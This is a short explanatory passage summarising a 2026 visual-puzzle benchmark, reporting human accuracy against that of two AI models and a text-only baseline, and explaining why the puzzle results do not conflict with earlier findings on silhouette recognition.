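Repeated looking helps most in tasks that require searching the whole picture. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%, GPT-5.5 solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Without the pictures, GPT-5.5 still solved 2.4%. These results do not contradict those on silhouettes, because solving the puzzles is very different from naming an object, and people and models had only one object to identify in each silhouette.
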